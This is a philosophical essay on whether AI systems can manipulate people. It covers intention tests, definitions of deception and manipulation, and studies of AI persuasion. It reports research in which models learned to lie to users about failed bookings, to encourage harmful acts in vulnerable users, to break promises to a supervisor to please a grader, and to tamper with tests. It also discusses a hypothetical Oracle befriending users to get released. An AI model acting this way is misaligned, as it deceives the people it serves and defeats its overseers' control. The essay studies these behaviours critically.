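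One could test the Oracle in the befriending case by telling it that its user will release it at noon regardless of what it writes. If the warmth disappears, the Oracle was probably using it to get out, but if it remains, it may be only a habit left over from training.

Ward and colleagues discuss a game-playing program that was trained with a coin always at the far right of the level and learned to run to the right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to run right because that led to the coin, but it did not intend to get the coin. An Oracle with a habit of warmth could likewise satisfy the explanatory condition and still fail the test for intention.

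The test seems to give the wrong result for the Oracle that ruins the bank. If the bank were certain to fail anyway, the Oracle would still forecast failure, because that would be the accurate forecast. The definition therefore implies that the Oracle intended to be accurate but didn't intend the bank to fail. Yet the Oracle chose that forecast over another honest one because of what the depositors would do.

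A forecast can both cause an outcome and describe it. If the outcome is guaranteed, the Oracle no longer has a reason to give the forecast to cause it, but can still give the forecast because it is accurate. Another test is to hide the forecast from the depositors and see whether the Oracle changes it. But the Oracle that says 10.5 would also change its forecast, and it may only be allowing for its influence. Hiding the forecast therefore shows whether an answer depends on its effect, but not whether the Oracle intends that effect.

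Another problem is that changing what a machine reads may change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it read the name, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

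Ward and colleagues also accept that the behavioural definition may apply to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat seems to meet it, because it stops heating when something else is sure to keep the room warm. They reply that the definition is more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. That is reasonable, but people who deny that an Oracle has intentions can say that it only resembles a rational agent.

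### Acting as if it had an intention

To avoid this dispute, the first version of *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* proposed that an AI system manipulates people if it acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change them intentionally and covertly. In this sense, a system has an incentive to do whatever would improve its score in training.

The words "as if" let the definition cover systems that have no incentives. Suppose engineers set a recommendation system's parameters at random and never train it, and by luck it covertly keeps people watching in many different settings. The paper counts this as manipulation. It also counts a table of stored responses, if they covertly influence everyone who uses it in a wide variety of settings. But a table that happens to influence one person in one setting and otherwise responds at random probably isn't manipulative.

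The explanatory condition leads to a different conclusion about the untrained system, because nothing selected its recommendations for their effect on people. Their success is a coincidence, however often it happens. People who accept this conclusion think the history of a behaviour matters, while the "as if" definition depends only on the pattern of behaviour.

The paper acknowledges that its definition has a serious problem, because every behaviour fits some goal. The stranger in the restaurant acts exactly as if their goal were to sit there and make Daniel want a drink. The paper suggests considering only goals that describe a system's behaviour compactly. "It writes whatever will get it released" could summarise thousands of the Oracle's messages, whereas a goal invented to fit one lucky message would be about as complicated as the message itself.

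The same idea helps with the two forecasting Oracles. The one that predicts 10.5 behaves as if it wanted to be right after publication, and we can explain its answer without adding that it wants the company to do well. To explain why the other Oracle predicts the bank's failure, we have to say that it favours outcomes that are easy to predict, which is much closer to a goal of influencing depositors.

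But a machine without intentions might still act as if it had one. Defenders of the intention requirement can therefore accept everything the paper observes about such a machine and still deny that it manipulates anyone. The definition also requires the influence to be covert, so it has the same trouble with open manipulation as the hidden-influence account.

### The dispute over machine intentions

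Language models are the closest thing to an Oracle today, and philosophers disagree about whether they have beliefs and intentions. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* describes two main arguments that they do.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, and separately Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, argued in 2025 that attributing such states to language models is the best way to explain and predict what they do. We explain why a friend took an umbrella by saying that she expected rain and wanted to stay dry, not by describing her neurons. Similarly, saying that a model noticed its mistake is more useful than listing the numerical weights that produced its next word.

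Opponents answer that the behaviour of language models is too unstable to justify attributing beliefs and desires to them. Rephrasing a question can change a model's answer, but it doesn't usually change a person's belief that the train leaves at nine. There are also rival explanations of the behaviour. Emily Bender and colleagues described language models in 2021 as "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns from their training data. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models play roles, in which case the beliefs and desires may belong to a character and not to the model.

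Role play is especially relevant to the befriending case, where an Oracle might write like a lonely prisoner because its training data contains many stories about prisoners. Perhaps only the fictional prisoner wants to get out. The user would really release the Oracle, but that doesn't show that the Oracle intended it. Similarly, an actor who really steals a wallet while playing a pickpocket is a thief only if he, and not just his character, intends to steal it. Someone who accepts the role-play explanation can say that the Oracle has no intention of its own.

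The other argument is based on the model's internal activity. Researchers give a model many true and false statements, record its internal activity, and train a simple program to tell from the activity which statements were true. If the program succeeds, the pattern it uses might be the model's belief that a statement is true. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 that, to count as a belief, such a pattern should be accurate, coherent, and similar across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its answers. Philosophers and researchers still dispute how far the known patterns meet these conditions. They have a similar dispute about patterns that seem to represent goals, although experiments suggest that some of these patterns help cause behaviour such as lying.

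Thormann proposes weaker versions of belief and desire, called g-beliefs and g-desires, to make agreement easier. Together they cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if its g-beliefs are true. They must also combine flexibly, so that a sufficiently different g-belief or g-desire leads to different behaviour. A thermostat has them in a very limited way, because it responds to both the measured temperature and the setting. A table has none, and an animal's alarm call doesn't involve any if it always produces the same response.

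G-desires may be enough for the aim Baron's account requires, since the three-year-old who cries for a biscuit has a fairly simple aim too. But the child also feels hungry and disappointed, and a critic could say that these feelings make her aim real. If so, no amount of flexible behaviour would show that the Oracle has an intention, and the experiments that follow could show only why it gives its answers.

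### Training a model to please its users

Companies can train chatbots on their users' ratings, which are free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, which had already had safety training, to write more replies like those users had liked and fewer like those users had disliked. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies.

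In one setting, users discussed their problems with the chatbot as if it were a therapist. Some wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. The researchers then made these users a small minority and described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the rest were independent and gave more sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice.

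The model treated two users differently even when their stories were almost identical apart from their character traits. The most plausible explanation for the harmful replies is that encouragement had won good ratings from one kind of user and not from the other. If the model had encouraged everyone, the explanation might instead have been that its training made it less careful.

It is less clear that the model got these ratings by harming anyone's judgement, since the users already wanted to do the harmful thing. Another setting gives clearer evidence. Users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. They gave it good ratings because they believed this, so their false belief helps to explain why the model learned to lie, as the explanatory condition requires.

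Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the lies by using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. One would expect this if the chatbot had learned to lie because lying worked. Adding ordinary safety training data didn't help much with the therapy conversations either, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total.

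To learn more about the model's reasons, the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying. Some of this reasoning was openly manipulative, but most of it justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its reply, so even the openly manipulative reasoning may not prove that the model had an intention. People can also be wrong about their own motives, as Joan is about her presents. But her relatives can check what she says against years of her behaviour, while the researchers could check the model's reasoning mainly against its replies.

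No real people took part in the experiment. It shows that training can teach a model to exploit users who reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed instead of whom it was talking to. They wanted to know whether models do what their developers want or what they think their grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. As long as it rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, much like the two kinds of Oracle trained on old share prices.

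The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader and the developers disagreed. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Neither set showed an AI acting on them.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its programming task. The model was a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run that included no safety training. The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the later version's behavior depended much more on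 what it believed the grader rewarded.

The researchers could have told the model what the grader wanted, but models sometimes recognise such statements as a test and change their answers. The test that Ward and colleagues propose has the same problem. An Oracle told that it will go free at noon might suspect a trick, and its next message would then be little evidence of why it had been so warm.

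These results are better evidence of an aim than a habit would be. The two copies had the same history until they read the documents, so earlier training alone can't explain why only one kept its promise. Each seems to have combined a new belief with an existing tendency to do what the grader wants, which is roughly the flexibility that Thormann requires.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a different model on programming tasks, and the model had learned to cheat by changing the tests that checked its work. Højmark and colleagues gave copies of this model documents describing which of two equally good ways of writing code the grader preferred. Reversing the grader's preference changed how often the model chose one of them by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents didn't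 mention the tricks the model had used to cheat, so it had apparently learned to please the grader in general, not just to repeat those tricks.

The trend during o3's training comes from a single run, and most of the tests used short programming tasks. The experiments also don't show that a model intended to influence the supervisor. It had to make the promise to continue, and it may have been indifferent to whether anyone believed it.

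Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose, such as keeping its developers from modifying it. Either kind of Oracle might befriend a user whose ratings determined its score. An Oracle that wanted only approval would probably lose interest in the user once the ratings no longer affected its score, while one with a further purpose might stay friendly if it still needed someone to release it from confinement.

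When the user is the grader, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model that seeks the grader's approval is seeking the user's. If it sought that approval flexibly, it would have something very like an aim to influence the user, even if it had no interest in escaping. If it also didn't care how it won approval, it would come close to meeting Baron's conditions for manipulation. Anyone who still denied that it was manipulative would have to explain why this aim was not a real one.

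## Whether true answers and good arguments can manipulate

A chatbot that tells people a failed booking has succeeded is lying to them. An Oracle might steer its users just as effectively without saying anything false. It could do this by choosing which true things to say based on what the user will believe or do as a result.

Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that an AI system could mislead people without stating any literal falsehood, and uses two examples to show how. In an ancient story, the oracle at Delphi told Croesus, the king of Lydia, that he would destroy a great empire if he went to war with the Persians. He went to war, and the empire he destroyed was his own. The second example is a news channel that constantly reports crimes by members of one group. Viewers may come to think that the group commits unusually many crimes, even if every report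 is accurate and no presenter ever says so.

Croesus could have protected himself by asking which empire. In 2021, Owain Evans and colleagues suggested that people could routinely question a truthful AI like this. They could ask whether they would change their minds after researching the topic for a day, or whether an impartial auditor would find the last answer misleading. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough, because people can't question an advertisement, and a capable system might discourage the right questions by winning trust it hasn't earned. Only the second problem could arise with an Oracle, since its users can always ask another question.

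One-sided conversations can have a lasting effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a side experiment in which about 2,900 people were given an incentive to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot presented social media positively to some people and weighed the pros and cons with the others. Afterwards, the first group was 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than the second (a standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary), and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The chatbot wasn't restricted to true statements, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of selecting which truths to tell.

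### Every answer leaves something out

Suppose someone asks the Oracle whether to move to Lisbon. The Oracle can't include every relevant fact, so it has to choose which ones to mention and which to put first. Since every answer requires such choices, it may seem unfair to call them manipulative.

The encyclopedia's story about the crowded subway car is a good reply to this, because unavoidable bumping doesn't excuse a man who shoves his rival out of the door. An Oracle has to mention something first, so putting rents before the weather is like swaying into a neighbour. Leaving out the risk of earthquakes because it would put the user off is more like the shove.

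The reply shows that selection can be manipulative, but it doesn't show which selections are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of nutrition labels, which are accurate but may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. Governments require the labels partly for that effect. Most people wouldn't call them manipulative, presumably because they help shoppers better understand what they are buying.

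Whether an omission is deceptive also depends on what the listener is entitled to expect. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, discusses the difference between deceiving people and keeping them in the dark. Someone who hides a fact may only leave another person ignorant, without giving her a false belief. But Cohen quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deceptive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. People don't expect a car dealer to praise a competitor's brakes, but they do expect an Oracle to mention the facts that bear on their question, since answering questions is its only job. The same omission could therefore be fair in an advertisement and deceptive in an Oracle's answer.

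An Oracle might also manipulate people without withholding anything. Cohen imagines a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen thinks the company has manipulated but not deceived them, because the colour of a pill doesn't state or imply anything that could be false. An Oracle can similarly give one option three lively paragraphs and the other a dull sentence. The user would have all the facts but might still choose the first option because it took up more space.

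### Tarsney's definitions

Tarsney wanted definitions of deception and manipulation that could support rules for AI. The definitions should cover misleading truths as well as falsehoods. They should not depend on what the AI believes or intends, partly because philosophers disagree about whether it believes or intends anything, but more importantly because a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Finally, the standard for judging an answer should be the user's own considered view, not somebody else's opinion of what is true or good for her.

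The requirement about the user's own view is meant to prevent paternalism. A system whose goal was to give people correct beliefs might hide evidence of vaccine side effects so that nobody overreacted. A system whose goal was to improve people's lives might exaggerate how quickly exercise makes them healthier. To permit such things, someone would have to decide which beliefs are rational and what is good for people. Tarsney points out that this would promote the beliefs and values of developers or regulators.

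His definitions are as follows:

- A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
- A statement is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think about it. Tarsney doesn't assume that she draws the right conclusions or even reasons well, so researchers could test the standard, at least roughly, by giving people the information and time and then asking them what they think.

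Suppose a user thinks a new railway line has a 0.5 probability of opening on schedule, but would put it at 0.7 under semi-ideal conditions. She starts 0.2 away from her considered view. An answer that moves her to 0.4 is deceptive because it leaves her 0.3 away, while one that moves her to 0.65 is not, because it leaves her only 0.05 away. An answer that moves her to 0.95 moves her in the right direction, but it is still deceptive because it makes her overconfident and leaves her 0.25 away. An Oracle could easily cause such overconfidence by mentioning only the evidence that the line will be ready.

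In borderline cases, the verdict depends on how one measures the distance. Tarsney suggests a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which treats misplaced near-certainty as a large error. If an answer moves the user from 0.5 to 0.88, simple subtraction puts her slightly closer to 0.7 (0.18 away instead of 0.2), but Kullback–Leibler divergence puts her further away (about 0.11 instead of 0.08).

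There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two choices, so Tarsney compares what the person does with what she would otherwise have done. Suppose a user plans to take the train to visit her mother. The Oracle truthfully tells her that the flight takes only an hour, but doesn't mention that the airport is three hours from her mother's house, and she decides to fly. The answer was manipulative if she would have thought the train better after seeing all the timetables, but not if she hates trains and would have preferred to fly anyway, whatever the Oracle intended.

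A fully informed user can endorse an action she would not take herself. Someone who had already seen every timetable would have no reason to look one up, but she would want her less informed self to do so. An Oracle that gets the user to check the timetable is therefore not manipulating her.

These definitions are much stricter than the rules people apply to each other. A lawyer can say she is confident of her client's innocence when she isn't. A car company can advertise a safety award without mentioning that a more respected organisation gave its award to a competitor. Tarsney thinks societies can tolerate this because people expect it and no one is vastly more persuasive than anyone else. But AI systems can write to millions of people individually, and they may become better than any human at misleading with truths and become advisers that people trust without thinking. He also notes that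 people could enforce strict rules on AI that they could never enforce on each other.

Tarsney is willing to extend "deception" and "manipulation" to behaviour that people would not ordinarily describe that way. Like Pepp and colleagues' ameliorative approach, this approach gives a reason to hold Oracles to a certain standard, but it doesn't show that an Oracle that falls short of the standard manipulates people in the ordinary sense.

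### Honest answers that lead people astray

The strictness becomes a problem with honest mistakes. Thormann gives the example of Mary, whose phone shows the wrong date. She tells John that it is Tuesday and they are late for a seminar. He laughs at her because it is Monday, but she shows him the phone and he believes her. Mary has moved John away from what he would believe if he had all the relevant information, so Tarsney's definition counts her statement as deceptive, even though she believed it herself.

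Thormann makes the same point about AI. Suppose a language model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, although there isn't one. When a user asks about it, the model says it exists and links to a forum post. If the model has beliefs, or something like them, it has told the user what it believes. Tarsney's definition also covers many hallucinations, the falsehoods that language models produce by accident. Thormann concedes that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not what it is for someone to deceive.

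Some honest errors don't count as deception under Tarsney's definition. If all the public evidence gives a 90% chance of sunshine and an Oracle says so, it hasn't deceived anyone if it then rains, because a fully informed user would also have expected sunshine. The definition also includes the words "tends to", so one reader's odd misunderstanding of a clear answer doesn't make it deceptive. The difficult cases are mistakes that the speaker could have avoided by knowing what other people already knew.

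One could solve this problem by combining Tarsney's standard with Pepp and colleagues' explanatory condition. An answer would then be manipulative only if it tended to lead people away from what they would endorse and occurred partly because of that tendency. Mary shows John her phone because it will convince him, but she would also have shown it if it really had been Tuesday, so the fact that it misleads him doesn't help explain what she does. The same is true of the model that links to the forum, if training taught it to cite sources whether or not they were right. It would be different if training had favoured confident made-up answers because users liked them better than "I don't know".

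Tarsney might not want this addition, because an Oracle that gives doctors the wrong dose by mistake can kill as many patients as one whose training made it mislead them, and a regulator has reason to prevent both. But a rule against carelessness could cover the mistake. If we also call the mistake "manipulative", we can no longer use the word to warn people that fixing the one wrong answer may not be enough.

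People who reason badly raise a different problem for Tarsney's definition of deception. Imagine a man who would still think the moon landings were fake after reading everything about them, because he would find the conspiracy websites more convincing. The Oracle gives him a good argument that the landings happened, and for the moment he accepts it. This moves him away from the belief he would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, so by Tarsney's definition the Oracle deceived him with a true statement and a good argument for it. Tarsney could reply that the alternative is to let the Oracle's makers decide which users are too foolish to count. That is a serious worry about rules for AI, but it doesn't make it more natural to say that the Oracle deceived the man.

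### Good arguments as levers

In the arguing case, the Oracle gives a sound argument only because the argument will work. Suppose engineers ask it about a dam, and it correctly proves that the dam is about to fail, so they repair the dam. The Oracle's training rewarded whatever got repair crews to visit the site, and it would have used flattery or a false alarm if either had been more effective.

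A reason can justify a conclusion, and it can also cause someone to accept the conclusion. Claudia Mills uses this difference to describe manipulators. An honest adviser offers reasons because they justify what she recommends. A manipulator chooses reasons for their effect on people, and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it persuades them. The Oracle at the dam fits this description of a manipulator.

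But Mills also says, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", and knows that they are bad. The Oracle has the attitude that Mills attributes to manipulators, but it doesn't do what she says they do, because it gave the engineers no bad reasons.

On Moti Gorin's account, someone can manipulate people by giving them good reasons. According to the encyclopedia, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it need not bypass or subvert anybody's rationality. One way to understand tracking is to ask what would have happened if the reasons had been different. If the dam had been safe, an honest adviser would have said so, while the Oracle would have found some other way to bring in the crew. The Oracle's influence therefore doesn't track the reasons, even though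 the engineers reason well. The word "deliberately" suggests that Gorin's manipulator needs an intention, so the account wouldn't cover an Oracle without one.

Gorin's view explains why people feel manipulated when they learn about a hidden motive. Suppose Ravi wants Ana's office and gives her excellent reasons to take a job abroad. She takes it and later finds out his motive. She will probably feel used. But if she goes over his reasons again and they still seem good to her, it is hard to say what he did to her judgement. Her discovery is a reason not to rely on Ravi next time, because it bears on how trustworthy he is.

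Someone who freed the Oracle out of fondness could review the decision in the same way but would find no reason to support it. This seems to be the important difference between the befriending and arguing cases, and a good reason to deny that the Oracle at the dam manipulates anyone.

However, the pure form of the arguing case may be rare. A mathematical proof settles its conclusion, but most reasons for doing something can be outweighed. "I could help to cure diseases" may be a true statement and a good reason to release the Oracle, but the danger is a much better reason not to. An Oracle that gives the first reason and never mentions the second is selecting what the user hears. Its argument contains no error, but she ends up with a view she would reject if she knew about the danger.

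Barnhill's, Klenk's and Tarsney's accounts agree about some of these cases and disagree about others.

| Case | Barnhill, with the explanatory condition | Klenk | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts, chosen to produce a decision the user would reject if she knew more | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| A sound argument, given only because it works | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation, if she would endorse the result |
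| Charm that leads her to a decision she would endorse anyway | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| An honest mistake that leads her to a worse decision | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |

The selective Oracle is manipulative on all three accounts, which is fairly strong support for the claim that true answers can manipulate. It is also manipulative on the intention view if it has the sort of aim that view requires.

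Charm is the most awkward case for Tarsney's definition. By that definition, Barnhill's nurse hasn't manipulated the heart patient she flirts with if he would endorse taking his medicine after reading about his condition. Many people would say she has manipulated him, though for his own good. Tarsney accepts influence through intuition and habit as long as it leads people to beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection. This may be the right priority for a regulator, who has more serious problems to deal with, but it means the definition can't explain why someone might resent such treatment even when it turned out well.

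### Trusting a reliable Oracle

People who consult an Oracle usually won't examine its arguments. A user asks for the boiling point of ethanol, reads the answer and believes it. Such influence involves no deliberation, so one might think it bypasses reason.

*Alignment of Language Agents* defines an AI system's message as manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the message bypassed her deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state or put her under pressure. The paper suggests measuring the benefit by the system's training objective, so errors that gain the system nothing don't count as manipulation. Suppose engineers reward the Oracle whenever a user accepts its answer. The user who believes what it says about ethanol benefits it by doing so, and she hasn't deliberated. The definition therefore seems to imply that the Oracle manipulated her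 by giving a correct answer to a simple question.

The paper accepts a broad definition of manipulation for the sake of safety. But if an Oracle manipulated people every time they believed it, its makers could prevent manipulation only by making it less believable.

Tarsney replies that a system might bypass deliberation simply by being so trustworthy that people believe it without thinking, and that what matters is what it leads them to believe. The answer about ethanol leads the user to believe exactly what she would believe after looking it up, so it is neither deceptive nor manipulative.

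One could also deny that trust bypasses reason. Someone who has compared a hundred of the Oracle's answers with a textbook has already done her reasoning, just as a driver who chose her map carefully doesn't need to reconsider the choice at every junction. On this view, trust is reasonable if it depends on the Oracle's record and would weaken if the answers got worse, but not if it depends on the Oracle's friendly manner, even when the answers happen to be right.

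People may not be good at noticing when answers get worse. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, checked the factual claims that AI systems and people made while trying to persuade others about British policies. When more of the claims were inaccurate, listeners were hardly any more likely to think the persuader had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These were short conversations with strangers, so listeners had no track record to go on. An Oracle's regular users would have one only if they sometimes checked its answers.

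Trust also lets an Oracle influence people in ways that Tarsney's definition misses. He says he relies on navigation apps so blindly that one could easily send him past particular restaurants. If the detour adds ten minutes, he would prefer the direct route on reflection, so by his definition the app has manipulated him. But suppose two routes are equally good and the app always chooses the one with the restaurant that pays it. He is no worse off by his own standards, so the definition doesn't count this as manipulation unless he then stops for a meal he would regret. Klenk would object to the choice of route, because the app's reason for it has nothing to do with the driver's reasons. An Oracle with millions of trusting users could affect many decisions in this way without giving anyone worse advice than the alternative.

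### Persuasive power

AI systems are now better than expert humans at persuading people in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with an AI system or a person, and asked them again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further on a 100-point scale than a neutral conversation did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

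The AI systems may have changed people's minds without manipulating them. A good teacher changes more minds than a bad one, often because she explains things better. Deciding whether the influence was manipulation requires knowing how it worked and what it led to.

Hackenburg and colleagues have some evidence about how the AI systems persuaded people. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims predicted very well how far listeners changed their views, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

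Hackenburg and colleagues mention several possible explanations that their data can't distinguish. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to contain an argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, whatever the arguments are. This looks like rational persuasion if listeners are weighing true claims one by one, but it is closer to Cohen's blue pills if they are impressed by the length of the list. The persuasive effect could be the same size in either case.

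The instructions in the policy experiments resemble the arguing case. The researchers told the AI systems to provide information because earlier work had found this to be the most persuasive strategy. On Klenk's account, the conversations might therefore count as manipulation even when all the information was true and relevant. The debaters might also count as manipulators, because they chose the policies they expected to argue for most persuasively. If that seems too harsh on the debaters, it is a reason to doubt that using good arguments for their effect is enough for manipulation.

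Velez and colleagues' main experiment compared hidden persuasion with open persuasion. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against some of its users' opinions on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The hidden campaign changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have moved the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

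On the hidden-influence account, the hidden campaign was manipulation and the open conversation probably was not, so here the more manipulative method was about ten times weaker. This is partly because the chatbot in the hidden campaign mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in that group never saw it do so. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the hidden arguments, the effect was only 0.068. Users in the hidden-campaign group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, so the method was not perfectly hidden.

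Neither result shows whether people ended up with opinions they would endorse. The chatbot argued for a basic income with people who opposed it and against one with people who supported it. This suggests that it didn't choose its side on the merits, the kind of indifference Klenk describes. By Tarsney's standard, however, it could have helped both groups if reading the evidence would have made both less certain, or misled both if each would have kept its original view. Testing this would require giving people the evidence and time to consider it.

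Tarsney proposes a test of this kind. Evaluators would record what people believe at first, after talking to the AI system, and after studying the subject properly. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for each system, so he suggests training other AI systems to detect misleading answers and add the missing context. He is fairly hopeful about these "defensive systems" because he thinks it is generally easier to lead people toward what they would believe on reflection than away from it. Liars, for example, have to keep their stories consistent.

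In Hackenburg and colleagues' results, inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones, at least when nobody was there to correct them, which is a reason for caution. An Oracle that misleads people only with truths doesn't have to keep a false story consistent, because true statements never contradict each other. A defensive system could still tell Croesus that the prophecy didn't specify which empire would fall. It would have more trouble with a user who already knows all the facts about the Oracle and wants to release it because the two have become friends.
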